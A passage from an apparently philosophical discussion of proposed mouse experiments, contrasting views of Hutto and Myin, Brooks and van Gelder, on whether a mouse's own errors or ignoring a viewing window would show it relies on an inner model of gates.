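The recordings could also show a mouse acting on an error of its own, which has no equivalent in the Othello studies. Mice make many mistakes, and on some trials the decoded gates would be wrong although nobody had edited them. The mouse would be acting on that error if it then took the route that suited the decoded gates. Hutto and Myin could still call this a malfunction, but Brooks and van Gelder would find it hard to deny that the mouse had used an inner stand-in for the gates.

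Finally, researchers could put a window in the waiting area, so that the mouse could walk over and see the gates. Brooks would expect the mouse to use the window and stop keeping track of the gates. If the mouse ignored the window, the decoded gates stayed accurate, and edits still changed its route, then the mouse would be relying on an inner model even though it could have looked.
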